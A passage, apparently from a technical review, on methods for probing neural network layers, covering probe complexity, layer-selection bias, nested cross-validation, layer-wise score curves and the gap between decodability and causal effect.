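Selectivity and description length give opposite results on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context. A probe with two intermediate layers is more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity is negative. But the description length, measured with a variational code, is 267 kilobits for the random tags and only 163 for the real ones. After training, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two intermediate layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 214 and 137. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them,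 but the description length was never shorter for the random tags. Description length was also stable across random starting weights, while accuracy varied enough to change which of ELMo's upper two layers scored higher.

Description length would suit the Othello comparison. Two-layer probes for colour and linear probes for mine and yours differ by only about one point in accuracy, but a two-layer probe with 128 hidden units has 43 times as many weights. Description length would show how much of that extra capacity the colour labels need. However, it depends on the type of probe. If only linear probes were allowed, the colour labels would get a long code even though a simple rule converts them into mine and yours.

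### The case for simple probes and the reply

Supporters of simple probes argue that these probes detect information in a form the model can easily use. Each later layer starts by computing weighted sums of the activation, so it can directly use a feature that a linear probe can read. A linear probe can also do little computation of its own, so researchers are less likely to mistake the probe's work for the model's.

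Hewitt and Liang found that their two-layer probes often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suggest that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them, making a distinction the model may never have made. The linear probe made this error less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two-layer probe made fewer errors overall, so preferring the linear one would lead to more misreadings in total.

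The main objection to simple probes is that a model may encode features nonlinearly. Transformer layers contain small networks that can compute the same kinds of functions as a two-layer probe, so the next layer can use a feature even if it isn't linear. Hewitt and Liang partly agree. Their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy at finding which word another word depends on in a sentence, while a two-layer probe reached 92.3%. They conclude that the simpler probe can't extract some information about grammar, and in such cases they recommend a two-layer probe with limited capacity to keep it selective.

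Researchers who used only linear probes with colour labels on Othello-GPT would have concluded that the model hardly tracks the board, while those who used only two-layer probes would have missed the simpler description in terms of mine and yours. Using both types of probe is therefore more informative than using either alone, and a large gap between their scores is a reason to look for a better target.

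In *Refit the Probe*, linear probes for one feature score only 0.560 at the second layer of some transformers. A probe with one hidden layer does no better, at 0.525, so a simple nonlinear encoding is unlikely to explain the low score. Yun and colleagues used only two-layer probes, so we can't tell from their results whether the BabyAI models encode the agent's cell linearly, or whether a different description of the board would make its objects easier to read.

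## Choosing the layer and the bias this brings

A six-layer model yields six probes for every target, and papers often report only the best one. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Train a separate probe on the activations after each layer l, from 1 to L.
2. Score all L probes on the same unseen cases, which gives one score M_l per layer.
3. Report the highest of these scores as the score for the target.

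This best-layer score is a reasonable way to judge whether a probe can decode the feature anywhere in the model. But step 3 uses the same scores to choose a layer and to report how well its probe does. Part of the top layer's lead usually comes from luck with the particular test cases, so its score is too high on average. Statisticians call this selection bias or the winner's curse. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), it also affects clinical trials and tests of trading strategies on past prices.

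### One table row can combine several layers

In BabyAI, Yun and colleagues took the highest score across the six layers separately for each metric, so the five scores in one row of their tables may come from up to five different layers.

The Missing-State model's scores probably come from more than one layer. Yun and colleagues observed that its upper layers encode more about the whole board than its lower layers, but less about the cells around the agent. The 75.2% for Neighbor-Type in GoToLocal therefore probably comes from a lower layer than the 64.4% for Board-Type, and there may be no layer where probes reach both. The row shows that each feature can be decoded from some layer, but not that any single layer encodes them all at the reported accuracies.

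Yun and colleagues don't specify whether they chose the layer on the validation set or on the test set of 100,000 trajectories. If they reported the highest test score across layers, that score has a selection bias whose size can be estimated. Choosing the layer on the validation set and then reporting its test score would avoid this bias.

### The expected excess for equally good layers

Suppose that all L layers have the same true accuracy μ, the accuracy their probes would reach on an unlimited number of cases. On a finite test set, layer l scores μ + ε_l, where ε_l is a random error that averages zero. Its typical size is the standard error σ, which for accuracy on n independent cases is

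σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

The score of a layer fixed in advance is right on average, because its errors cancel out over many test sets. The highest score is not, because a layer is more likely to win when its error is positive. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed,

E[max M_l] = μ + σ · c_L,

where c_L is the expected maximum of L independent standard normal numbers.

Two layers are enough to show where the excess comes from. The larger of two numbers a and b equals (a + b + |a − b|)/2. If a and b are the two layers' errors, a + b averages zero, so the excess is half the expected distance between them. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about picking the best treatment in a randomised experiment, derives this excess for two equal means as √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2π), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors. If both equal σ, the excess is 0.56σ.

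The table gives the excess in percentage points for a true accuracy of 70%.

| Layers | c_L | 200 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 100,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it. It grows only slowly with the number of layers.

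Even if Yun and colleagues chose the layer on the test set, the bias in their accuracy scores should be about 0.2 points or less. The standard error of mAP follows a different formula, but it should also be small with 100,000 test boards. The Missing-State model's narrowest lead over its untrained copy is 8.6 points, which is far too large for selection bias to explain.

### Correlated errors and clear winners

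Errors at different layers are rarely independent, because every layer's probe faces the same test cases. A board that is hard to read at layer 4 is usually hard at layer 5 too. If any two layers' errors have correlation r, each error can be written as

ε_l = σ(√r · C + √(1 − r) · E_l),

where C is the luck that all layers share and E_l is the luck of layer l alone. C raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't affect which layer wins. Only the second term matters, and the expected excess becomes

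σ · √(1 − r) · c_L.

With r = 0.9, the 4.1 points for six layers and 200 cases fall to 1.3.

The layers may also differ in true accuracy. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) covers this case by defining the bias as the expected difference between the winner's observed value and its true value. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is largest when many candidates are close together. For two layers with independent errors, 200 test cases and accuracies near 70%, the winner's observed accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by an average of 1.8 points if the layers are equally good, 1.0 point if one is truly five points better, and 0.2 points if it is ten points better. The table above is therefore close to a worst case.

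Two-layer probes start from random weights, so two training runs on the same layer can end with different accuracies. Choosing the best of six runs therefore favours lucky ones, however large the test set is. The best-scoring probe's measured accuracy may be correct, but its layer may be no better than the others.

Averaging several runs per layer reduces this problem. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) used linear probes to predict language model errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. Carmichael shortlisted up to five layers using one training run per layer, then trained seven more probes with new random starts on each shortlisted layer and chose the layer with the best average. The reported scores come from the same seven runs, so a little bias remains. Carmichael argues that this bias is limited because scores differ little between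 layers near the peak. That is reasonable, since choosing among layers with almost equal scores can't have raised the reported score much.

### Measured sizes

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much the choice of layer adds in practice. They trained linear probes on six networks that process EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. For each network and dataset, they chose the layer ŝ with the best validation score and compared its test score with the highest test score of any layer:

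selection penalty = max_s M_s(test) − M_ŝ(test).

They did this for trained and untrained copies of the six networks on three datasets, which makes 36 cases. The penalty averaged 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reached 0.191 in one case.

Choosing the layer on validation data also changed conclusions about where the information is. If researchers choose the layer by test score, the chosen layer can never score below the last one, because the last layer is one of the candidates. In 9 of the 36 cases, an earlier layer seemed to beat the last layer under this rule, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the last. For one network, the layer chosen by test score led the last layer by 0.006, while the layer chosen on validation data trailed it by 0.139. In 11 cases, an earlier layer kept its advantage when chosen on validation data, and the largest advantage was 0.202.

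Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their study of spelling in 16 language models. They probed 12 layers per model with about 800 examples per task, divided into three folds that shared no query words. For each fold they chose the layer that did best on the other two, then averaged the three resulting scores. The highest average score of any layer exceeded this figure by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

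The next table splits the EEG penalties by dataset, using the values that Jeon and colleagues report for each case.

| Data | Cases behind each score | Mean excess of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 159 windows from four people | 0.075 |
| EEG, imagined movement, new people | 1,152 windows | 0.016 |
| EEG, imagined movement, same people | 2,600 windows | 0.011 |
| Spelling in language models | about 800 examples | 0.001 to 0.019 |

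The amount of data explains part of the difference. The EEG penalty falls as the test set grows, and the Alzheimer's dataset accounts for most of the average. But under the formula, sampling error alone can't explain 0.075. If the 159 windows were independent and half came from patients, a ROC-AUC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025. Choosing the best of twelve equally good layers with independent errors would then add about 0.04.

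However, the 159 test windows aren't independent. They come from four people, and recordings from one person resemble each other, so the test set contains far less information than 159 independent cases would. The penalty also includes real differences between layers. If the validation set covers different people from the test set, the layer that works best for one group may work poorly for the other, and the test maximum then beats the chosen layer partly because the chosen layer really is worse for the test group.

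Acharya and colleagues drew all their folds from the same vocabulary, so a layer that did well on two folds usually did well on the third. They also averaged over 16 models, which evens out extreme cases. With 800 independent cases, 12 equally good layers and 70% accuracy, the formula gives a bias of 0.026. Errors shared between layers or a clear peak in accuracy would bring this down to the range they found. Their estimate may be slightly too low because, as they point out, the probes that chose the layer for a fold had partly trained on that fold.

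World-state studies that use simulators should have a layer-selection bias closer to that of the spelling study, or smaller, because researchers can generate many more test cases and the validation and test data come from the same program. The risk of bias rises when researchers score only a small subset, such as the few boards on which an object moved.

### A three-way split

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of cases and score it on another.

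1. Divide the sequences into training, validation and test sets, keeping each game or trajectory whole.
2. Train one probe per layer on the training set.
3. Score every probe on the validation set and choose the layer with the highest score.
4. If data are scarce, retrain the chosen layer's probe on the training and validation sets together.
5. Score this one probe on the test set and report the result.

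The chosen layer's validation score is still too high on average, but it is not the score reported. The layer's test score is unbiased because the test cases were not used to choose it.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, followed these steps on a task where a language model reads about eight entities, each paired with an obligation, and must then recall one of the obligations. They divided 600 trials into thirds and tested whether a probe could find the right obligation when the model's answer was wrong. Across 14 models, probes beat the 12.5% baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points.

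The split was necessary here because the score covers only the trials a model got wrong, which number 63 to 178 of the 200 test trials, depending on the model. With 63 trials and a probe accuracy of 29%, the standard error is 5.7 points. If such a model had 24 equally good layers with independent errors, reporting the best layer's test score would inflate the result by about 11 points, more than half of the average lead.

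The drawback of a three-way split is that the choice of layer is noisy. The chosen layer changed between repeated runs on 10 of the 16 models that Ravulapalli and colleagues tested. This does little harm if the candidate layers are equally good, but when several nearly tie on a small validation set and differ on the test set, the result can depend on which one is chosen. For this reason, one trained network in the EEG study beat its untrained copy on the Alzheimer's data by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another. Publishing the scores of all layers lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice.

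Li and colleagues used the same validation data to compare layers and to report their lowest Othello error rates. But with two-layer probes, the trained models' error rates are so far below the untrained model's that selection bias could not explain the difference.

### Nested cross-validation

A three-way split wastes data when there are only a few hundred cases. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by testing on each part in turn, but reporting the best layer's cross-validated score introduces the same bias. According to *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026), Varma and Simon showed this on simulated data in 2006 and removed the bias with nested cross-validation. Cawley and Talbot found in 2010 that the bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

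Nested cross-validation puts the choice of layer inside a second loop:

1. Divide the data into an outer training set and an outer test set.
2. Divide the outer training set into, say, five parts. For each layer, train a probe on four parts, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the fifth once.
3. Choose the layer with the best average score and retrain its probe on the whole outer training set.
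4. Score that probe once on the outer test set.
5. Repeat with other outer splits and average the outer test scores.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used this method on 444 programming tasks. The probes used a language model's activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Di Cicco made 50 outer splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training. Within each training set, five-fold cross-validation chose among eight layers and five strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights. That takes 50 × 5 × 8 × 5 = 10,000 probe fits, which is feasible for linear probes but would take a lot of compute for large two-layer ones.

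The average ROC-AUC on the outer test sets was 0.881. Every one of the eight layers won at least twice.

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen, of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 0.881 therefore estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe does on new tasks. It is not the score of layer 30 or any other single layer, so researchers who want to make a claim about one layer need a score for that layer alone.

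Nested cross-validation can still choose only among the layers it is given, and Di Cicco gave it the top eight of 36. The two layers chosen most often are the lowest of these, so a better layer may lie below them. The 50 test sets also overlap heavily, since each contains about 89 of the same 444 tasks, so Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 is probably too narrow if it treats the splits as independent.

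Some studies use nested cross-validation to check whether a simpler procedure was biased. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which probes language models for signs of invented answers, the simpler procedure overestimated performance by at most 0.010. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes whether a model's answer is correct, compares the two procedures and finds differences of +0.005 and −0.026. This comparison gives little evidence about layer choice, because the inner loop searched only over the number of probe dimensions, which the simpler procedure fixed at eight. The −0.026 difference may be only because another number suited the smaller model better.

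### A layer fixed in advance

Researchers avoid selection bias if they choose the layer before they see the scores they will report. They could take the layer from an earlier study or choose it using other data. For example, they could find the best layer for GoToLocal and then report the score at that layer for MiniBossLevel.

A poor choice of layer can lower a probe's score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias in text on every layer of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On easy data, probes on all layers scored close to a perfect ROC-AUC of 1, so the choice hardly mattered. On harder data, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points, and which layer was best varied with the model and the type of bias. The paper recommends avoiding the last layer and scanning the layers of each model.

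Part of the best layer's lead over the last layer may come from selection, since the maximum can't be lower than the last layer's score. The last layer wasn't the best in any of eight comparisons, but this would happen about half the time if 12 layers were equally good and had independent errors ((11/12)^8 ≈ 0.50).

Researchers who have only one small test set and have already looked at every layer can still widen the uncertainty range. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* describes methods that compute ranges wide enough to cover the true values of all candidates at once, then report the winner's range. A simple version for six layers divides the permitted 5% error rate by six, so each range extends 2.64 standard errors in either direction instead of 1.96. At 70% accuracy on 200 cases, that is ±8.5 points instead of ±6.4. The paper's method widens the range less when few candidates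 are close to the winner.

### One layer for all metrics

A three-way split removes the bias from each score, but the scores in one table row can still come from different layers. To describe what a single layer holds, researchers must choose one layer jointly for all targets. The table shows invented validation scores for three layers of a BabyAI model.

| | Board-Type | Neighbor-Type | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
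| Lower layer | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Middle layer | 60 | 74 | 67 |
| Upper layer | 64 | 60 | 62 |

Choosing the best layer separately for each metric gives scores of 64 and 80, but no single layer reaches both. Choosing the layer with the highest mean across the two metrics gives the middle layer, which scores 60 and 74.

Averaging the metrics gives more influence to those that vary widely between layers. If location accuracy ranges only from 97% to 99%, it will hardly affect the choice. Researchers could instead average each layer's ranks across the metrics, or choose the layer whose worst score is highest. They should choose the rule before looking at the scores, because trying several rules is another form of selection.

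Joint selection also reduces the bias from choosing a layer on the test set. If K metrics have independent errors and the same standard error σ, the standard error of their mean is σ/√K, and the expected excess of each metric also shrinks by a factor of √K. For five metrics, six layers and 200 cases, the expected excess falls from 4.1 points to 1.8.

Jung and colleagues used joint selection in their study of what language models encode about upcoming events in a story. They divided each model's 500 stories into 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. For each model, they chose the single layer with the highest validation Macro-AP averaged over all distances, from the next event to the furthest one they could score. Because the scores for near and distant events come from the same layer, a decline with distance can't come from a change of layer.

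Picking the layer with the highest test-set score separately for each distance would probably have made the decline in scores with distance look too shallow. Few stories are long enough to test the furthest events, so the scores at those distances have larger standard errors, and picking the highest would inflate them more.

Jung and colleagues tried to make stories more social by editing activations. For this experiment, they chose a different layer, the one whose probe best predicted whether the next event would be social. Choosing the layer separately makes sense here because the experiment concerned only that feature.

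### The metric that chooses the layer

The choice of layer can depend on the metric, even when the data are the same. In the earlier ten-cell example, one probe had higher accuracy (0.80 against 0.70) and another had higher mAP (1 against 0.69). If these probes came from two layers of one model, we would select the first layer using accuracy and the second using mAP.

It is usually best to choose the layer by the metric that the study will report. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with ROC-AUC, and notes that an earlier study chose the layer by accuracy but also reported ROC-AUC. It compares all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation on the training data, so the evaluation sets don't affect the choice, and it takes the earliest layer if there is a tie. A rule for ties is also useful in world-state studies, where several layers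 may score 100%. Log loss could separate such layers because it also depends on how confident the probe is.

Indirect measures can also mislead. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* compares choosing layers by cross-validated score with choosing them by Cohen's d, the distance between two classes' means in units of their standard deviation. Cohen's d picked layers scattered through the network, but the best layers were adjacent. Only choosing by cross-validated score consistently matched or beat the best single layer.

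Choosing the layer by one metric and reporting another doesn't bias the reported score, provided the choice and the score use separate data. It may miss the best layer for the reported metric, but that is sometimes worth accepting. Ravulapalli and colleagues reported probe accuracy on the trials their models got wrong, but chose the layer by probe accuracy on the whole validation third. If a model fails on 60 of 200 validation trials, using only the failed trials would make the choice of layer much noisier.

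### The same procedure for the baselines

A comparison is fair only if the researcher chooses from the same range of layers for the baseline as for the probe. If a researcher reports the best of six layers for the trained model but only the last layer for the untrained one, the trained model has an advantage even when both are equally good. Yun and colleagues avoid this by taking the maximum over layers for both. The baseline that copies the first state has no layers to choose from, so it gets no such advantage, but with 100,000 test cases the effect is negligible.

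Choosing the layer with the best test score inflates the scores of both trained and untrained networks, but not necessarily by the same amount. In the EEG data, the selection penalty averages 0.047 for trained networks and 0.021 for untrained ones, so choosing on the test set would have exaggerated the benefit of training by 0.026 on average. Choosing on validation data avoids this problem.

An untrained network's score also depends on its random initial weights. When Jeon and colleagues compared two random initializations of the same untrained networks, the scores differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in one case. Several initializations, with the layer chosen separately for each, make a more reliable baseline than one.

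Di Cicco applied nested cross-validation to all three predictors in the programming study. The probe on the full activations scored 0.881. A second probe, on activations from which Di Cicco had removed the linear effect of prompt length, scored 0.842. Di Cicco chose its layer separately from the first probe's in every split. The third predictor used only prompt length and scored 0.657. It had no layer to choose, but its regularisation strength was selected in the same inner loop.

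Comparisons between models of different depth also need care, because the best of 32 layers is more likely to score high by chance than the best of six. In preliminary runs, Acharya and colleagues probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from, so they switched to 12 evenly spaced layers for every model.

Researchers can also measure the score that the whole procedure yields by chance. They shuffle the training labels, train a probe on every layer and record the best score, then repeat this several hundred times. For a yes-or-no feature with 200 balanced test cases and six layers with independent errors, the best test score would average about 54.5% rather than 50%. A best-layer score of 54% with the real labels would then be no evidence that the feature is decodable.

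## What the curve of scores over layers shows

The curve of scores over layers shows how easy a feature is to decode at each layer of the model, while a best-layer score reports only the peak. The way transformers work doesn't support the inference that the model computes the feature at the peak layer.

### Why a peak does not locate a computation

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. If x_l is a token's activation after layer l, A_l the output of the layer's attention step and F_l the output of its small network (the feedforward network), then

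x_l = x_{l−1} + A_l + F_l.

This running sum is called the residual stream. A feature that layer 2 adds to the sum stays there until a later layer changes it. Probes on layers 2 to 6 might then all decode it almost equally well, and selection bias alone could put the peak at layer 5.

Later layers can also change the feature's form. If a linear probe reads the feature as w · x, a layer whose output is perpendicular to w leaves the reading unchanged, while a layer that adds the opposite of the feature's component along w erases it. A layer can also copy the information into another direction or combine it with other features. The score then peaks at the layer where the feature's form best suits the probe, which may be several layers after the model computed the feature.

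A sudden rise is better evidence that something happened at that layer, but it may only be attention copying the feature from another token. In BabyAI, for example, a model could compute the agent's position at one action token and copy it to the next action token at layer 3. The score of a probe on the later token would then jump at layer 3, even though the model computed the position at the earlier token.

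A probe's score can fall at later layers even when the information is still present. In the Sudoku transformer, Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes for candidates score 100% at layers 4 to 6 but drop sharply at layer 8. Their probes for the digits in rows, columns and boxes still score 100% at layer 8, and those digits determine the candidates of every empty cell.

One possible reason is that a linear candidate probe has to add up three signals, for the row, the column and the box. Suppose each signal lies between −10 and −1 when the digit is absent and between 1 and 10 when it is present. The separate probes are then always right. But a digit present only in the row can give a sum of 1 − 10 − 10 = −19, while a digit absent from all three can give −3, so no threshold on the sum separates such cases.

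### The BabyAI curves

Yun and colleagues plotted all five scores against depth for GoToLocal. From the bottom layer to the top, the Complete-State model encodes less of the whole board, while the Missing-State model encodes more of it, including the agent's location, but less of the agent's surroundings.

They suggest that the top layers of the Complete-State model mainly act as a policy, choosing the next action, while those of the Missing-State model mainly infer the current board. They call this a hypothesis in the main text but present it as an observation in an appendix table caption. "Hypothesis" is the better word, because the probes measured only what can be decoded at each layer.

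The part about the Missing-State model has another problem. Both models compute the next action from the top-layer activation of the same token that the probe reads, so the top layers have to act as a policy in both. If part of the board became readable only after the last layer, no later layer could use it to choose the action. Later tokens couldn't use it either, because attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below.

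The Missing-State trends could instead reflect a change of format. The score for the agent's surroundings falls with depth, even though scores rise for the agent's location and the whole board, which together determine those surroundings. Lower layers may encode cells by their position relative to the agent, and upper layers by their fixed position on the board. Loss of information is also possible, because Board-Type reaches only 64.4% at best and the missing cells could be the ones near the agent.

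For the Complete-State model, the evidence fits the policy account better. The best transformer layer scores 16.4 points below the state encoder's vector on Board-Type but only 1.1 points below it on Neighbor-Type. Yun and colleagues conclude that the layers keep local information and discard the rest. However, the encoder's vector belongs to a state token, while the probe reads an action token, which may never have received the whole board. The decline in scores from layer to layer is therefore stronger evidence of discarding than the gap between the encoder and the best layer.

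A probe for the next action at every layer would help test the hypothesis that the Complete-State model's upper layers turn a board into a decision. If they do, the next action should become easier to decode in those layers as the whole board becomes harder to decode.

### The accuracy-weighted mean layer

When several layers have similar scores, a small change in the data can move the peak a long way. A more stable summary is the accuracy-weighted mean layer, also called the centre of mass. If a_l is the accuracy at layer l, and the layers run from 0 to L − 1, then

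mean layer = Σ l · a_l / Σ a_l.

Dividing by L − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer), so models of different depths can be compared.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used this measure on language models with 6, 12 and 32 layers. Their linear probes classified word pairs as synonyms, antonyms, unrelated, or pairs in which one word is more general or more specific than the other. The best layer varied across relations and models without a consistent order, and its 95% confidence intervals were wide. The mean layer stayed close to 0.5 throughout, and they conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers.

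But a completely flat curve also has a mean layer of 0.5, and their curves are fairly flat, with the best layer only 2 to 9 points above the average. If a 32-layer model had an accuracy of 75% in its last four layers and 65% in all others, its mean layer would be 0.51, even though accuracy rises only near the end.

Subtracting a baseline makes the measure more informative because it then shows where training made the feature easier to decode. Each weight becomes a_l − b_l, where b_l is the score of an untrained copy at the same layer, or zero if the difference is negative. If the untrained copy scored 65% at every layer, the mean layer in the example would be 0.95. The measure becomes unstable if the trained model barely beats the baseline.

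Both versions of the mean layer can have the same value for a curve with one peak in the middle and a curve with two peaks at opposite ends, so papers should report the curve as well as the mean layer.

### The cross-layer transfer matrix

A curve can stay flat while the form of the feature changes, because researchers train a new probe at every layer. They can test for such changes with a cross-layer transfer matrix, whose entry T_ij is the score of a probe trained on layer i and tested on layer j. The diagonal is the ordinary curve.

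If the layers between i and j add nothing along the probe's direction w, then w · x stays the same and the probe works equally well at layers i and j. High scores away from the diagonal are therefore evidence that a feature persists in the same form.

Kniazev and Fijalkow made such a matrix for their 243 probes for digits in rows, columns and boxes. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on all later layers, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 are almost perfect on one another's layers. They describe this as a sharp transition at layer 4 and say the representation is absent before it.

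The block from layer 4 to layer 7 is good evidence of a stable code. The early probes' failure is harder to interpret. It shows that they do not decode the later layers' code, but the early layers could hold some of the same facts in another form. The diagonal scores, where each probe is tested on the layer it was trained on, can be used to check for this.

The threshold may also be part of the problem, because the matrix uses exact match. On later steps of a puzzle, the same probes' exact-match scores fell while their ROC-AUC stayed high. A second matrix with ROC-AUC would show whether this also happens between layers.

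### State changes in a robot model

Molinari and colleagues trained probes on layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 of the robot-arm model OpenVLA to predict how its encoding of the scene would change. They conclude that the middle layers are best. In their detailed results, which list the best probe for each of four sets of tasks, the best layer depends on how far ahead the probe has to predict.

| Steps ahead | Layer 7 best | Layer 15 best | Layer 22 best | Layer 30 best |
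|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

The earliest layer tested was always the best for predicting changes over one step, so the conclusion about middle layers holds mainly for changes over 10 or 30 steps. These longer changes were also much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.33 to 0.67, compared with 0.09 to 0.18 for one step.

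All nine winning probes at layers 15 and 22 received the current scene's encoding as well as the layer's activation. Their scores therefore show which layer adds the most to that encoding, and a different layer may hold the most information by itself. Only four layers were tested, so the true peak could also lie between them, for example at layer 11. The weak results at layer 30 are more consistent, since that layer never came first.

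### The component within a layer

A layer also contains several places to attach a probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them, including the attention output, the activations inside the feedforward network and the residual stream at the end of the layer. It reports more than 144,000 evaluations of linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models.

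In the vision models, probes scored highest inside the feedforward network, just after its nonlinear step, for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. They scored highest on the residual stream for only 5.9%. In the language models, probes usually scored highest on the normalised vector that enters the feedforward network. At 60% of the model's depth, probes on this vector beat probes on the final residual stream by an average of 2.4 points, while probes on the residual stream at the same depth gained only about 0.5 points.

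Normalisation rescales a vector without adding information, so part of the gain probably comes from a scale that suits the probe. The vector inside the feedforward network generally has more dimensions than the residual stream, which gives a linear probe more weights. The highest-scoring component may therefore be the easiest for the probe to use rather than the one with the most information.

Odonnat and colleagues used test scores to choose the best combinations of layer and component, so they call the resulting gains upper bounds. They also chose the two places they recommend after seeing these results.

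Diera and Scherp found that probes usually did better on the residual stream than on the outputs of attention or the feedforward network. This is compatible with Odonnat and colleagues' study, because each of those outputs is only one layer's contribution to the running sum, while the best locations to probe in their study were transformed versions of the whole sum. Researchers probing for world states should state which component they probed, since "layer 4" alone is ambiguous.

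### Decoding and causal effect in a counting model

Researchers can draw a second curve by editing the activations at one layer at a time, letting the remaining layers run, and measuring how much the output changes. This curve can peak at a different layer from the one where the probe scores highest.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares the two curves in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts the black shapes (one to ten) in an image. The model turns image patches into tokens and computes its answer from an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the others. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. They also used activation patching, which copies a token's activation from one image's run into another's at the same layer.

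| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object token, probe accuracy | low but rising | above 90% |
| Object token, effect of copying | changes the answer | none |
| CLS token, probe accuracy | above 90% | high |
| CLS token, effect of copying | none | changes the answer |

The most surprising result comes from copying object-token activations in the middle layers. One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. Copying A's activation from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A was in both images, so the activation must carry some information about the rest of the image. The effect was incomplete with more objects. Copying one shape's activation from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2, not 3.

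The final-layer result follows partly from the model's design. No attention step follows the last layer to move information from an object token to the CLS token, so the object token can't affect the answer however well it encodes the count. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing new information into the CLS token after the middle layers, which would reduce the effect of an edit made there.

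The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is weaker evidence. The probes had about 7,700 weights but only 750 training images, so more data or a two-layer probe might recover more of the count. Patching also replaces the whole activation, so the change in the answer may come from information other than the count.

### A narrow effect in Chameleon-7B

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied Chameleon-7B, a language model that also processes images as tokens. They subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from that of text tokens to get a single direction v. They then removed this direction from the activations at one layer while the model solved problems in text:

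h ← h − (h · v)v.

Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a task about following directions by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 changed accuracy on the first task by only 0.8 points. Putting the direction back at layer 6 after removing it at layer 5 recovered 8.0 points.

Probes could distinguish the two kinds of task at every layer, a much wider range than that of the causal effect, but the tasks' different vocabulary can explain this. A probe restricted to the direction v scored highest at layer 5, where the causal effect also peaked in this model, but it scored well from layer 0 to layer 15. The probe curve alone would therefore not have shown how narrow the causal effect is.

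The direction also accounts for only 0.14% of the activation's squared length at layer 5, after subtracting the layer's average. That is about five times the share of a random direction. Features with such a small share can still affect the output.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite case in BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe on the corresponding direction in the understanding pathway reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively reduce performance on spatial tasks.

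### What carries over to world-state models

Neither the counting model nor Chameleon-7B is a world-state sequence model like those used for BabyAI or Othello. The counting model classifies complete images instead of predicting a next item. Chameleon-7B does predict the next token, but the direction v separates text from images and doesn't describe the state of a board. The layer numbers from these two models therefore don't apply to world-state models, but the difference between decodability and causal effect still does, because it arises from the residual stream and attention that all these transformers share.

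The Sudoku transformer allows a direct comparison on a real world state. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activation at the end of the clues along their probe directions, so that it encoded the next digit as already placed. The model's score for placing that digit averaged 16.8 before the edit, and the table shows how much the edit lowered it.

| Layer edited | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
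|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score | 14.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 19.2 |

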